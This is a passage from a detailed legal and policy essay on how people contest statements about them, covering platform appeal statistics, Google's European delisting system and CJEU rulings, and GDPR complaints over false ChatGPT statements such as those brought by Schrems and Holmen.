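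The number of appeals also changes for reasons unrelated to errors. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, partly because it had begun to accept disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts. People use dispute bodies once they know they exist, according to *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, a Tech Policy Press article by an author from the centre. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2025) links that awareness to how prominently platforms direct users to dispute bodies. A platform could therefore reduce appeals by making the link to these bodies harder to find.

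Checking removal requests directly can identify errors even when nobody appeals. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of removal requests submitted through its public web form in 2025 to be probable false claims of ownership. The rate of attempted abuse was over ten times higher through the form than through YouTube's other copyright tools. The 6% figure covers only one type of error and is self-reported, but it does not depend on uploaders' willingness to appeal.

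An AI company's appeal statistics would be even less informative than YouTube's, because there is usually nobody to appeal when the company wrongly suppresses a true statement. A low appeal rate might therefore be no evidence that such mistakes are rare.

### Who goes quiet when an AI statement disappears

A copyright notice frightens people because it accuses them personally and threatens a penalty. Readers and journalists usually receive no such accusation or threat when a provider suppresses an AI statement, so the 75% figure in Penney's survey is weak evidence of how they would react.

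Readers who have not censored themselves still lose information when an answer leaves something out. Someone who asks a chatbot about the builder in Cardiff and isn't told of his fraud conviction may hire him. People cannot report in a survey on an answer they never saw. Researchers could instead run an experiment in which half the participants see an answer that mentions the conviction and half see one that omits it, then compare how many in each group would hire him.

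Journalists can lose readers when AI answers stop using their work, even if the article stays online. Over time, editors might have less reason to pay for investigations that few people find. This commercial effect is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Penney asked respondents to imagine a legal threat, and Matias and colleagues studied accounts that had received one.

Telling publishers about each suppression would let them object, but a badly worded message could create the fear it was meant to prevent. In Penney's survey, a notice sent to a friend made people more careful even though nobody had accused them of anything. Penney also found that telling users about their rights can reduce the chilling effect. A message to a newspaper should therefore explain how to object and make clear that nobody is accusing the newspaper of breaking the law.

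Providers receive complaints, and they may respond by making their models refuse to discuss some people. ChatGPT's name filter is an example, but it affected only a few known names, so it doesn't show how common such refusals are.

Counting refusals would not settle the matter either, because the count would combine appropriate refusals to describe people the model has no information about with refusals that withhold useful information, such as a description of Jonathan Turley's published work. Researchers would need to ask chatbots about well-documented facts and compare the answers for living people with those for similar people who have recently died, since libel and data protection law mostly protect the living. If chatbots refused more often when asked about the living, legal caution would be a likely reason.

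### When a false statement silences its subject

The caretaker in York might also keep quiet if a chatbot tells people that he is a fraudster. He may decide not to run for the parish council or write to the local paper, because either would lead more people to look him up. Removing the false statement could then produce more speech.

Penney's survey contains some indirect evidence for this. Under an imaginary law against online harassment, women were slightly less likely than men to expect to cut back on sharing their own work. Penney suggests that the protection made some women more willing to share, as the legal scholar Danielle Citron has argued such laws can. He acknowledges that the law may instead have deterred men more.

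At most 15% of respondents became more likely to share their own work because of the law, which limits how large the benefit could have been. The law made 34% less likely to share and made no difference to 51%. The survey also asked about harassment, which often consists of true statements or mere insults. People may react differently to a false accusation that a chatbot repeats politely to anyone who asks.

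European users bring many complaints about content that platforms fail to remove. Appeals Centre Europe accepted nearly 5,000 such disputes, compared with about 2,000 about content that platforms had removed. Most of the reviewed complaints about content left up succeeded, although many concerned hate speech against whole groups, and campaigning organisations as well as individuals filed them. These complaints come only from people and groups who complained, so they cannot show how many others had already stopped speaking up.

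## Search engine delisting of personal information

Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask Google to delist a page, which removes it from the results of searches for their name but leaves it online. This is probably the largest working system for people to challenge what a machine displays about them. Google refuses to delist about half of the links it is asked to remove, although it has granted nearly all copyright removal requests for web search.

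### The Google Spain ruling

The right to delisting comes from a complaint by a Spanish man, Mario Costeja González. A Google search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover social security debts. The notices were true and the newspaper had published them lawfully, but the matter had been settled for years. Spain's data protection authority did not require the newspaper to remove the notices, but it ordered Google to remove the links to them from its results. Google challenged the order in court.

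In May 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Google Spain* that a search engine is itself responsible for the personal data in its results. It must delist information that is "inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant, or excessive" unless the public's interest in finding it outweighs the person's privacy. The search company makes the first decision on whether to delist. The GDPR's later right to erasure exempts data needed for freedom of expression and information.

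A person can therefore have a true statement delisted, which libel law and Volokh's proposal would not allow. A rule this broad, applied to AI statements, would cover both the caretaker's false conviction and the builder's real one. The provider would have to decide whether the builder's conviction still matters to the public.

### How Google weighs a request

A requester fills in an online form with the address of each page, the searches that lead to it and a short explanation of how it concerns them. They must also send a document verifying their identity. Human reviewers make every decision, according to *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), in which Google employees studied 3.2 million links requested for delisting.

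The reviewers first check that the request is complete and that the requester has a connection to a European country. They then consider who the requester is, what the page contains and who published it. A politician has a weaker claim than a private individual. A page is more likely to stay in the results if it reports a violent crime or a fact that matters to the requester's customers. Reviewers also give extra weight to keeping a government record, because a public authority may have decided that people should know about it.

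Google emails its decision and briefly explains why if it refuses. The requester can then complain to the national data protection authority or go to court. Bertram and colleagues describe no stage at which the publisher can defend the page, so the reviewer has to consider readers' interests without hearing from anyone who represents them. The same is true when someone contests an AI statement.

### Who asks, and what Google grants

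By mid-February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 links, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It had delisted 51.3% of the links it had decided on and refused the rest. About 900,000 links were still awaiting a decision or more information. The totals exclude spam from automated systems, which Google stopped counting in 2017, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*.

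The share of links that Google agrees to delist has risen. Fortune (2018) reported 43.4%, and Bertram and colleagues found 44.5% for the five years to May 2019. Subtracting their totals from the current ones suggests that Google has delisted close to 60% of the links it has decided on since then, though this estimate is rough because Google has since corrected its counts. Demand has grown in at least one country, Poland, where people sent nearly 24,200 requests in 2025, up from about 13,800 the year before. Google approved about half, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026). Most of the requests concerned false content.

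The five-year study shows large differences between groups. These rates cover January 2016 to May 2019:

| Requester or type of site | Share of requested links | Share delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| Minors | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Public figures outside government | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Politicians and officials | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Companies | 2.2% | 0% |
| Social media | 13.1% | 52.9% |
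| Directories | 16.0% | 52.8% |
| News sites | 18.5% | 34.5% |
| Government sites | 2.4% | 19.1% |

Directories and social media mostly exposed addresses, photographs and other personal details. Most of the news and government pages concerned the requester's legal history, and such pages made up 17% of all removals. Italians and Britons asked for the delisting of news pages far more often than the French and Germans. Bertram and colleagues attribute this to the French and German press, which tends to leave people's names out of crime reports.

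Reviewers rejected 25.8% of requests for mistakes unrelated to the public interest, such as listing a page that was not in Google's index or giving the address of facebook.com instead of a particular profile. If the same share of links failed for this reason, Google delisted about 61% of correctly submitted links. That is still far below the copyright rate, but closer to it than the overall delisting rate is.

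A thousand requesters, mostly law firms and reputation companies, submitted 16.3% of the links but obtained 23.4% of the delistings. About 64% of their links were delisted, compared with about 41% of everyone else's. They may choose better cases or know how to present them. A contest mechanism for AI statements could similarly favour professionals over people like the caretaker, who would probably write his own complaint.

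The builder would be less likely to succeed with Google than with a provider that grants every request. Google refused a senior company figure's request to delist an article about his long prison sentence for attempted fraud, because the crime was serious and relevant to his profession. The builder's customers have a similar interest in knowing about his conviction, although its age would count in his favour.

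Reviewers can also be fooled. A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents that appeared to show he had been acquitted, and Google delisted 150 links. He later asked it to delist pages about his conviction for fabricating court documents about that acquittal. Only because of this request did the reviewers recheck his evidence, find that he had forged it and restore all 150 links.

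### Why Google refuses more privacy requests than copyright requests

Google granted 97.5% of copyright requests in 2011 and 2012. Legal exposure explains part of the contrast with privacy requests. Google can lose its safe harbor if it ignores a valid copyright notice, while wrongly refusing a privacy request usually leads to an order to delist the page. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, but regulators found only 205 violations of the right to be forgotten in the regulation's first five years, according to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026). That count covers all organisations, but even if every violation had been Google's, they would come to about one for every 5,000 of the roughly one million links it refused to delist in that period.

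The French regulator CNIL fined Google €100,000 for granting delisting requests without applying them to all its domains worldwide, not for wrongly refusing requests. The CJEU recounts the fine in its 2019 judgment on the dispute, which held that EU law did not require worldwide delisting.

Google can refuse delisting requests at little risk, but that does not explain why it pays people to read them, since ignoring them would cost less.

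Human review is more practical for privacy requests than for copyright requests because there are far fewer of them. In 2024, Google received privacy requests for about 814,000 links, or some 2,200 a day, while its copyright requests exceed a million a day. At ten minutes per link, handling all the privacy requests would take about 80 full-time reviewers, compared with about 36,000 for the copyright requests. Google took a median of 85 days to decide when the system was new. After January 2017, the median was six days, so human review at this scale can be reasonably fast.

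Google's handling of copyright complaints about Image Search also supports the volume explanation. Google received far fewer complaints about Image Search than about web search and removed only 58.8% of the links in them, although the same law applied to both. But the Image Search complaints were also worse, so volume may not be the whole reason.

Google's duty to weigh the public's interest best explains which privacy requests it refuses. In a copyright case, Google delists the link if the notice is complete and it finds no other problems, but it can refuse a complete privacy request because readers have a good reason to see the page. Google delisted 77% of the links in minors' requests and 13% of those in politicians', a difference that would be unlikely if it refused requests at random or merely to save money.

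These explanations are hard to separate because the privacy system differs from web copyright on all of them at once. Google also had its own reasons to refuse requests, since it had fought the *Google Spain* case and has an interest in keeping its results complete. The record does show that a provider can refuse many requests even when only the requester can appeal, as long as the provider has little to lose from an honest refusal. The record is weaker evidence that Google refuses the right requests, because Google's employees wrote the study, outsiders cannot see the pages at issue, and the published totals do not show how often regulators or courts overturn a refusal.

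If volume is the main obstacle, AI companies could afford to have people review disputed statements. OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests in 2024, not all of them about AI statements, which was less than half the number of privacy requests Google received that year.

### What a requester must prove

*Google Spain* did not settle who has to prove that a page is false. That question reached the CJEU in the case of TU and RE, two managers of a group of investment companies. A website had published articles criticising the group's investment model, along with photographs of TU with a luxury car, a helicopter and an aeroplane. Other publications had accused the website's operator of posting negative reports about companies and then offering to delete them for money. TU and RE asked Google to delist the articles as inaccurate, and Google replied that it did not know whether the articles were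 accurate.

The CJEU's *TU, RE v Google LLC* (2022) describes how German courts disagreed over the burden of proof. An appeal court in Cologne placed it on the requesters, reasoning that a search engine usually has no relationship with the publisher and cannot investigate the facts. The Federal Court of Justice thought it unfair to place the whole burden on either side. It suggested that requesters who could reasonably do so should first take the publisher to court and seek at least a provisional ruling.

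The CJEU's own adviser, the Advocate General, preferred to share the work. The requester would provide initial evidence that the content was false, and the search engine would then have to carry out checks, according to SCL's *Advocate General opinion on de-referencing*. The judges asked more of the requester and less of the search engine. The court's press release, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), gives the rule in these steps:

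1. The requester must show that the information, or a part of it that is more than minor, is "manifestly inaccurate". They need only supply evidence that they could reasonably be expected to find, and they do not need a court judgment against the publisher.
2. The search engine must consider that evidence and the interests on both sides. It does not have to search for facts that the request leaves unsupported.
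3. If the evidence is sufficient, the search engine must delist the page. Freedom of expression cannot justify keeping it in the results once a significant part has proved inaccurate.
4. If the inaccuracy is not obvious and no court has found it, the search engine may refuse. The requester must then be able to ask a regulator or court to investigate.
5. Once the search engine knows of such proceedings, it must warn users that they exist.

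Under section 512, disputed material is taken down before the dispute is resolved, whereas the CJEU's rule keeps a page in the search results with a warning if its accuracy is really in doubt. The CJEU's rule protects true reports from people who merely deny them, but it leaves a false report visible while a regulator or court investigates.

### An invented crime

The CJEU's rule concerns search results, so it would apply to a chatbot only by analogy. It would work well for Holmen, who could presumably have shown that the children he was accused of murdering were alive, and no provider could then have reasonably claimed that the accusation's truth was in doubt.

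The caretaker has a less obvious case. If he only writes that he has never committed fraud, the provider may refuse, since it does not have to look for evidence for him. A basic criminal record certificate would help, but it would not rule out a spent conviction. He would do better to add a newspaper report that gives the convicted man's trade and home town, which would show that the chatbot has confused him with the builder. If he sent both, the provider would have little ground for refusing.

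If the chatbot invented the conviction without a source, he may not have such a report. He also could not follow the Federal Court's suggestion of suing the publisher, because there would be no publisher. The CJEU's limit on "evidence that can reasonably be required" should then help him, since nobody can produce a record of a trial that never took place.

The reason for excusing search engines from investigating is also much weaker for AI companies. The Cologne court excused Google because other people had written the pages, but an AI company's own system wrote the answer, and the company can check whether the system retrieved a source for it. A court extending the rule to chatbots would therefore have good reason to make the provider identify its source first. If there was none, even modest evidence from the requester should be enough.

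### A disputed account of a real event

Suppose instead that a local newspaper reports that the caretaker locked a pupil in a boiler room, and a chatbot repeats the report accurately. The caretaker agrees that the pupil was in the room but insists that the door jammed, and he sends the provider a supporting letter from a colleague. The pupil's family says the newspaper's report is correct.

The caretaker's evidence casts doubt on the report but does not show that it is manifestly inaccurate, so the provider could leave the answer unchanged. If the newspaper had only got the date wrong, the error would be too minor to require removal. The caretaker could take the dispute to a regulator or sue the newspaper. If a court found in his favour, he could send the judgment to the provider, which would then have to remove the claim.

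While the case was pending, the provider would have to add a warning to the answer, perhaps a sentence saying that the caretaker disputes the account and has gone to court. This resembles the proposal to show a reply beside the answer, and the provider would find it just as hard to recognise when to show the warning. But the warning requires a court case, which discourages frivolous denials.

Under the rule, the builder could get his conviction removed as false only by forging evidence. Some people will do that, as the case of the businessman with the fake acquittal shows. People falsely accused of something that would have left no records may have to rely on a regulator from the start.

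### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a category for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, these include assessing and reducing systemic risks from the spread of illegal content, and risks to minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

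Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, set out the duties in more detail:

- Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the risks that arise from the design and functioning of its service.
- Article 35 requires it to take measures against those risks.
- Article 39 requires a public archive of the advertisements it shows.
- Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks and the measures against them, and lets other researchers use data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.
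- OpenAI must also undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports.

None of these duties gives a person named in an answer a right to have it reviewed, corrected or removed. The DSA's procedures for contesting individual pieces of content apply to other categories of service. Hosting services must let people report illegal content, and online platforms must also offer internal complaints and take part in independent dispute settlement. Search engines don't have to meet those requirements, so this designation gives the dispute bodies that hear complaints about Facebook and TikTok no power over ChatGPT's answers. A user can complain to a national regulator that OpenAI has broken the DSA, but the complaint does not entitle the user to a corrected answer.

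The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as an online platform. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that this would have brought content moderation duties, but also a safe harbor meant for companies that host other people's material. That classification would have implied that ChatGPT's answers come from someone other than OpenAI.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but in many conversations ChatGPT never searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does not, the new duties would cover a false claim of a criminal conviction that ChatGPT retrieved from a web page, but might not cover the same claim if the model generated it without a search.

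The designation could still help people indirectly. A risk assessment that takes fundamental rights seriously should cover false statements about individuals, and an auditor could ask how OpenAI handles complaints about them. Researchers could use Article 40 to request records of those complaints, which would partly make up for the lack of a public archive. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this kind of access to investigate whether Google's AI search summaries take readers away from news sites.

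### A hidden link and a missing answer

Delisting hides a link to a page that somebody wrote. Readers can still find the page by searching for the event instead of the name, using another search engine or visiting the website. If Google makes a mistake, it can restore the link, as it did with the businessman's 150 links. An AI provider that suppresses a statement by changing a model's parameters may find the statement much harder to restore. A reader who gets an incomplete answer also has no particular page to look for.

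Google's reviewers judge what a page contains and who published it, but an AI statement may have no page behind it. When a chatbot has invented a story, reviewers would have neither content on a page nor a publisher to assess. More than a quarter of delisting requests failed because of requesters' mistakes, even though web pages have fixed addresses. Complaints about chatbot answers, which can change, will probably contain more mistakes.

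Limiting removal to searches for a person's name could also work for chatbots when the information is true but outdated. A chatbot could leave Costeja González's old debts out of an answer about who he is, but still mention them to someone who asks about the auction. The limit makes no sense for false statements, which don't become useful when someone asks a different question.

AI summaries of retrieved pages are the closest match to search results, because the provider can stop using a particular page when someone asks about a particular person. But that is the wrong remedy if the page is accurate and the summary is not. Articles about Brian Hood correctly described him as a whistleblower, and hiding them would have removed the evidence that ChatGPT was wrong about him.

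The *TU and RE* judgment is a better model for that situation. Google had shown the managers' photographs as thumbnails in its image results, without the articles they illustrated. The CJEU required a search engine to weigh such thumbnails separately from the article, counting only the picture and any text shown directly with it. By the same reasoning, a provider should judge an AI summary on its own words and correct it if necessary, even when every page it draws on is lawful and true.

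## GDPR complaints over false chatbot statements

In principle, the GDPR already lets Europeans contest false statements that chatbots make about them. They can ask the provider to correct the statement and, if it refuses, complain free of charge to an independent data protection regulator, which can order a correction and fine the company. Since 2023, people have filed three such complaints about ChatGPT, and one regulator has opened its own investigation. No known ruling decides the central question of whether OpenAI must correct a false statement about a person.

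### A wrong date of birth

On 29 April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority, the DSB, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him, and he had asked OpenAI to erase it. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied that it could block all information about him but not the date alone, and it invoked the public's right to information. Schrems also accuses OpenAI of not disclosing where the wrong date came from.

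OpenAI had a point that blocking all mention of Schrems would keep the public from learning about his court cases against Facebook, which shaped European privacy law. But a wrong birth date benefits nobody, so the refusal to correct it rests entirely on the technical claim. The case is a good test because Schrems can prove the date with a passport, and correcting the error would not require removing anything true.

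The procedure has been less straightforward. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the DSB tried to get the two sides to settle in May 2024 and warned that it would otherwise send the complaint to Ireland. In June, OpenAI answered Schrems's request for his data, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In July, the DSB declared a letter from OpenAI confidential, although it had already sent noyb the full text. In September, the DSB concluded that the case did not belong to Austria alone, and in January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). noyb's table of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as pending in late October 2026, two and a half years after the filing.

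### An invented murder conviction

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false story that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had convicted him of murdering them and trying to murder his third son. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. He does have three sons, and the age gap in the answer is close to the real one, according to the complaint by noyb (2025).

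Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a template answer that did not address his case. On 20 March 2025, noyb filed a complaint for him with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian regulator. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false answer and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it produces accurate results about him. It also requested a limit on the use of his data during the investigation and suggested a fine.

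It is unclear what an accurate answer about Holmen would be, because he is not a public figure. Training a model to describe him correctly would require giving it facts about him that most strangers have no reason to know. An answer that the model has no information about him would serve him better, and a regulator could order that instead.

The complaint alleges a breach of Article 5(1)(d), the general duty of accuracy, but not of Article 16, the individual right to rectification. A win for Holmen could therefore establish that OpenAI broke the law without settling what a company must do when someone requests a correction.

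### How the complaints ended up in Ireland

Both complaints went to Ireland because OpenAI's main European office is in Dublin. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", when a company's use of data affects people in several countries, the regulator in the country where it has that office leads the case and the others cooperate.

In the Norwegian complaint, noyb argued that this office was a formality. A LinkedIn search had found only 22 employees there, mostly in sales and customer support, while the people who controlled the language model worked in the United States. The case did not stay in Norway despite this argument. According to noyb's log, the DPC was the lead authority by 30 June 2025, and the complaint was still pending in late November 2026, after 20 months.

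Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, complained to the Polish data protection authority in August 2023 after OpenAI did not correct errors he had found in a biography ChatGPT wrote of him. He says he did not go to the Irish authority because of the timing and because of a French precedent for disregarding an Irish office that lacked decision-making powers. The dates support his first reason, since Ireland did not recognise OpenAI's office there as its European establishment until February 2024. No decision on his complaint has come to light.

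Ireland's record suggests that these cases could take much longer. PPC Land (2026) describes a complaint about Meta from May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. The dispute was still in court in January 2025, when an EU court ruled against the DPC for refusing to investigate. But the DPC sometimes imposes heavy penalties. In 2025 it fined TikTok about €530 million, almost half the total value of GDPR fines recorded in Europe that year.

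### Italy's order and its annulled fine

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, acted without waiting for a complaint. After a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Twelve days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set conditions for lifting the ban. One was that OpenAI give people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, an online tool for correcting inaccurate personal data that ChatGPT had generated. Where correction was technically impossible, the tool had to offer erasure.

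Two days before its 30 April deadline, OpenAI reported that it had a form for objections and erasure but was still researching correction. It said people could send correction requests by email or through the same form. By November, it had decided to try to correct an error first, for instance by fine-tuning, and to keep the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether if that did not work. These exchanges appear in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation.

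Because of the second step, a person who asks for a correction can end up disappearing from ChatGPT's answers. Guido Scorza, one of the people whose names ChatGPT's filter blocked, was among the four board members at the meeting where the board adopted this decision.

In January 2024, the Garante formally accused OpenAI of several breaches, including a breach of the accuracy principle. OpenAI pointed to its warnings that answers could be wrong and to a study that found its models hallucinated less than those of its main competitors. It also said it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their rights between November 2022 and March 2023. OpenAI may have meant only Italy, since Alexander Hanff had written to the company in early 2023 about the false statement that he had died.

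The final decision imposed a fine of €15 million and a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the breaches as an unreported data leak, the lack of an established legal basis for training, a poor privacy policy, missing age checks and a failure to run an earlier information campaign. The fine did not rest on false statements about people. The Garante had sent its files on continuing infringements to Ireland, and these presumably included the accuracy charge, because OpenAI had argued that the DPC should handle accuracy.

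On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante had lost its authority over the case. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company opens a European establishment before the final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing infringements, not completed ones. The court disagreed, partly because a regulator would then have to analyse the infringement before knowing whether it had the power to do so. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

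This rule gives companies a way to move an investigation that is going badly to another country. Ireland recognised OpenAI's office 20 days after the Garante brought its charges. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, but ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the choice of country and the speed of recognition a "strategic lever". Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) uses the phrase "One Fine, Zero Survivors" in its title to describe the results so far.

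| Case | What ChatGPT got wrong | Started | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olejnik (Poland) | Details of his biography | August 2023 | No decision has come to light |
| Garante's charges (Italy) | People in general | January 2024 | Fine on other grounds, annulled March 2026 |
| Schrems (Austria, then Ireland) | Date of birth | April 2024 | Pending in October 2026 |
| Holmen (Norway, then Ireland) | A murder conviction | March 2025 | Pending in November 2026 |

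### Does the model itself contain personal data?

The DPC will have to decide several questions that the Rome court did not address, the most basic being whether a trained model contains personal data. OpenAI told the Garante in April 2024 that its model was not a database but strings of numbers, and that personal data should count as "dematerialised" once OpenAI had broken it into tokens for training. Hamburg's regulator reached a similar conclusion that July. Binns and Edwards dispute that conclusion, comparing a model to an encrypted file.

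In December 2024, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the DPC's request. Under its test, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely either that someone could extract that data from the model directly or that ordinary questions would bring it out, even by accident. Regulators must judge each model separately and consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use. The test is closer to Binns and Edwards's view than to Hamburg's. A chatbot that gives the correct birth dates of thousands of celebrities without searching the web would have trouble passing it.

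This dispute matters less than its prominence suggests for someone who wants an answer corrected. Hamburg's regulator accepts that people have rights over a chatbot's output, so even on its view Schrems could demand that ChatGPT stop giving the wrong date, though he could not demand a change to the model. noyb wants more, arguing that the GDPR covers data inside a company's systems as much as data it shows to others, and that hiding a false statement does not correct it. But model editing and unlearning have proved unreliable in tests, so an order to change the model could help Schrems less than an order to fix the answers.

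The dispute over whether a model contains personal data matters more when a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because whoever runs a copy can leave out the developer's filters. If the model contains none, a person defamed by its output would have to pursue each of those users separately and would have no claim against the developer over the model itself.

### Is an invented statement personal data?

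The EDPB's test concerns training data, but the murders falsely attributed to Holmen were not in that data. A model could pass the test for real facts about him and still generate a false claim that he committed a crime.

A statement counts as personal data only if it relates to an identifiable person. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that whether a hallucination qualifies depends on whether it appears to be fact or fiction. Henderson and colleagues make a similar distinction in libel law with their example of the invented robbery.

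It would be odd to exclude false statements from personal data, since the right to rectification exists to correct false data. European regulators took this view in a 2007 opinion on the concept of personal data. A stronger objection is that an invented statement may not relate to anyone. If a chatbot makes up a fraudster called Peter Brown and gives no other details, none of the hundreds of men with that name is clearly the subject. Holmen's case does not have this problem, because the answer combined an unusual full name with his home town and the number of his sons. The caretaker in York would also be identifiable if the answer mentioned his job and city, but he might not be if it gave only his name.

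A rule based on how a statement appears to readers would also keep a provider from avoiding responsibility by arguing that everything its model writes is a kind of fiction, since the model only predicts text. Someone who asks "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" expects a factual answer.

### What accuracy requires of a program that predicts text

Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Whether data is inaccurate depends on the purpose for which the company uses it. OpenAI could argue that its purpose is to generate plausible text, so a wrong birth date may not count as inaccurate.

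The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which the national regulators set up to coordinate their investigations, concluded in its May 2024 report that OpenAI must comply with the accuracy principle even though it trains its model to produce text and not necessarily to provide correct facts. The taskforce observed that users are likely to take the answers as factual, including answers about people. The report gives the regulators' preliminary views, so it does not bind the DPC or a court.

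Britain's Information Commissioner's Office gives more weight to a system's purpose. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, it said that a tool for inventing game storylines need not produce accurate output, but one that a company uses to summarise customers' complaints must. In its view, the more people rely on a system for information, the more accurate the output has to be. This approach has become less favourable to OpenAI since ChatGPT launched as a "research preview" in 2022, because ChatGPT now searches the web for facts about people and the European Commission has designated it as a search engine.

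Even so, "every reasonable step" cannot mean that a chatbot must never make a mistake. It makes sense to separate a provider's duties before anyone complains to it from its duties afterwards. Before a complaint, reasonable steps might include searching for sources and training the model to admit that it does not know someone. OpenAI's low hallucination rate is relevant at this stage, but it is a poor defence after a complaint, because if ChatGPT repeats the same falsehood about someone, its accuracy about others does not help that person. Schrems and Holmen had both written to OpenAI before they complained to a regulator, so the DPC could decide their cases without ruling on how accurate a chatbot must be in general.

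A regulator also needs a rule about proof. The Court of Justice requires a person requesting removal of a search result to provide evidence that the information is obviously inaccurate. Schrems and Holmen would easily meet that standard if it applied to chatbots.

### Whether a warning is enough

OpenAI told the Garante that ChatGPT had shown users a pop-up about possible errors since its launch, and that its help pages and terms included similar warnings. A warning could reduce the harm if it made readers check what they read.

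The taskforce wanted OpenAI to explain that ChatGPT's text may be biased or made up. It considered such warnings part of the duty of transparency, but not enough to satisfy the separate duty of accuracy. A lawyer for noyb similarly argues that a company cannot escape a law by announcing that it does not comply with it.

The taskforce has the better argument because a general warning appears on every answer, true or false, and so does not help readers work out which ones to distrust. An employer who reads that an applicant murdered his children may act on it without checking. Holmen worried that people would think there is "no smoke without fire". Readers would learn much more from a note that he disputes this specific answer, but OpenAI's warnings do not include one.

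### When the provider says it cannot correct the answer

OpenAI's reply to Schrems raises the question of whether a company is exempt from a duty that its technology cannot meet. The taskforce's report rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for non-compliance, because the GDPR requires companies to build data protection into a system from the design stage. If companies could plead impossibility, they would have a reason to build systems that nobody can correct.

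Regulators have been more flexible about the remedy. In its 2023 order, the Garante accepted erasure where correction was impossible. In its 2025 recommendations, France's regulator, CNIL, recognised that retraining a model for one person may be disproportionate and allowed output filters instead. It prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained. General rules would avoid keeping a list of complainants in the system, but a broad rule against naming people could remove far more true information than a blacklist would.

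These positions are compatible if the duty to correct applies to ChatGPT's answers rather than to the model itself. OpenAI may be unable to change a single birth date inside the model, and the tests of model editing make that credible. But it could stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date without changing the model, either by supplying a verified note when someone asks about Schrems or by having a second program check answers about him for that date. If a company can do either, being unable to edit the model does not make correction impossible.

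Erasure is a suitable fallback for Holmen, who wants people to stop reading about a crime that never happened, but a poor one for Schrems if OpenAI can only erase everything about him. Article 17's exception for freedom of expression and information supports OpenAI's refusal to remove him entirely, but it does not justify keeping a false date.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. In June 2026, the law firm ADVANT Nctm still treated the proposal's outcome as undecided. The proposal would not change the accuracy principle or the rights to rectification and erasure in Articles 16 and 17, but several of its GDPR amendments would affect how people use them.

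The most disputed proposal would change the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another company could. A provider might use this to argue that the numbers in its model are not personal data in its hands, but it could hardly argue this about an answer that names Holmen and his home town. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the new definition.

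Another amendment would confirm that companies can rely on their "legitimate interests" to develop and run AI systems without asking for consent. In exchange, people would get an unconditional right to object to this use of their data. Using that right could hurt someone like the caretaker, because removing accurate pages about him from the training data could make errors about him more likely.

The proposal would also let companies refuse requests for access to data when a person abuses the right of access for purposes other than data protection. People who want to know where a false statement came from often have another purpose, such as preparing a libel suit. Companies could refuse their requests if regulators regarded that as abuse.

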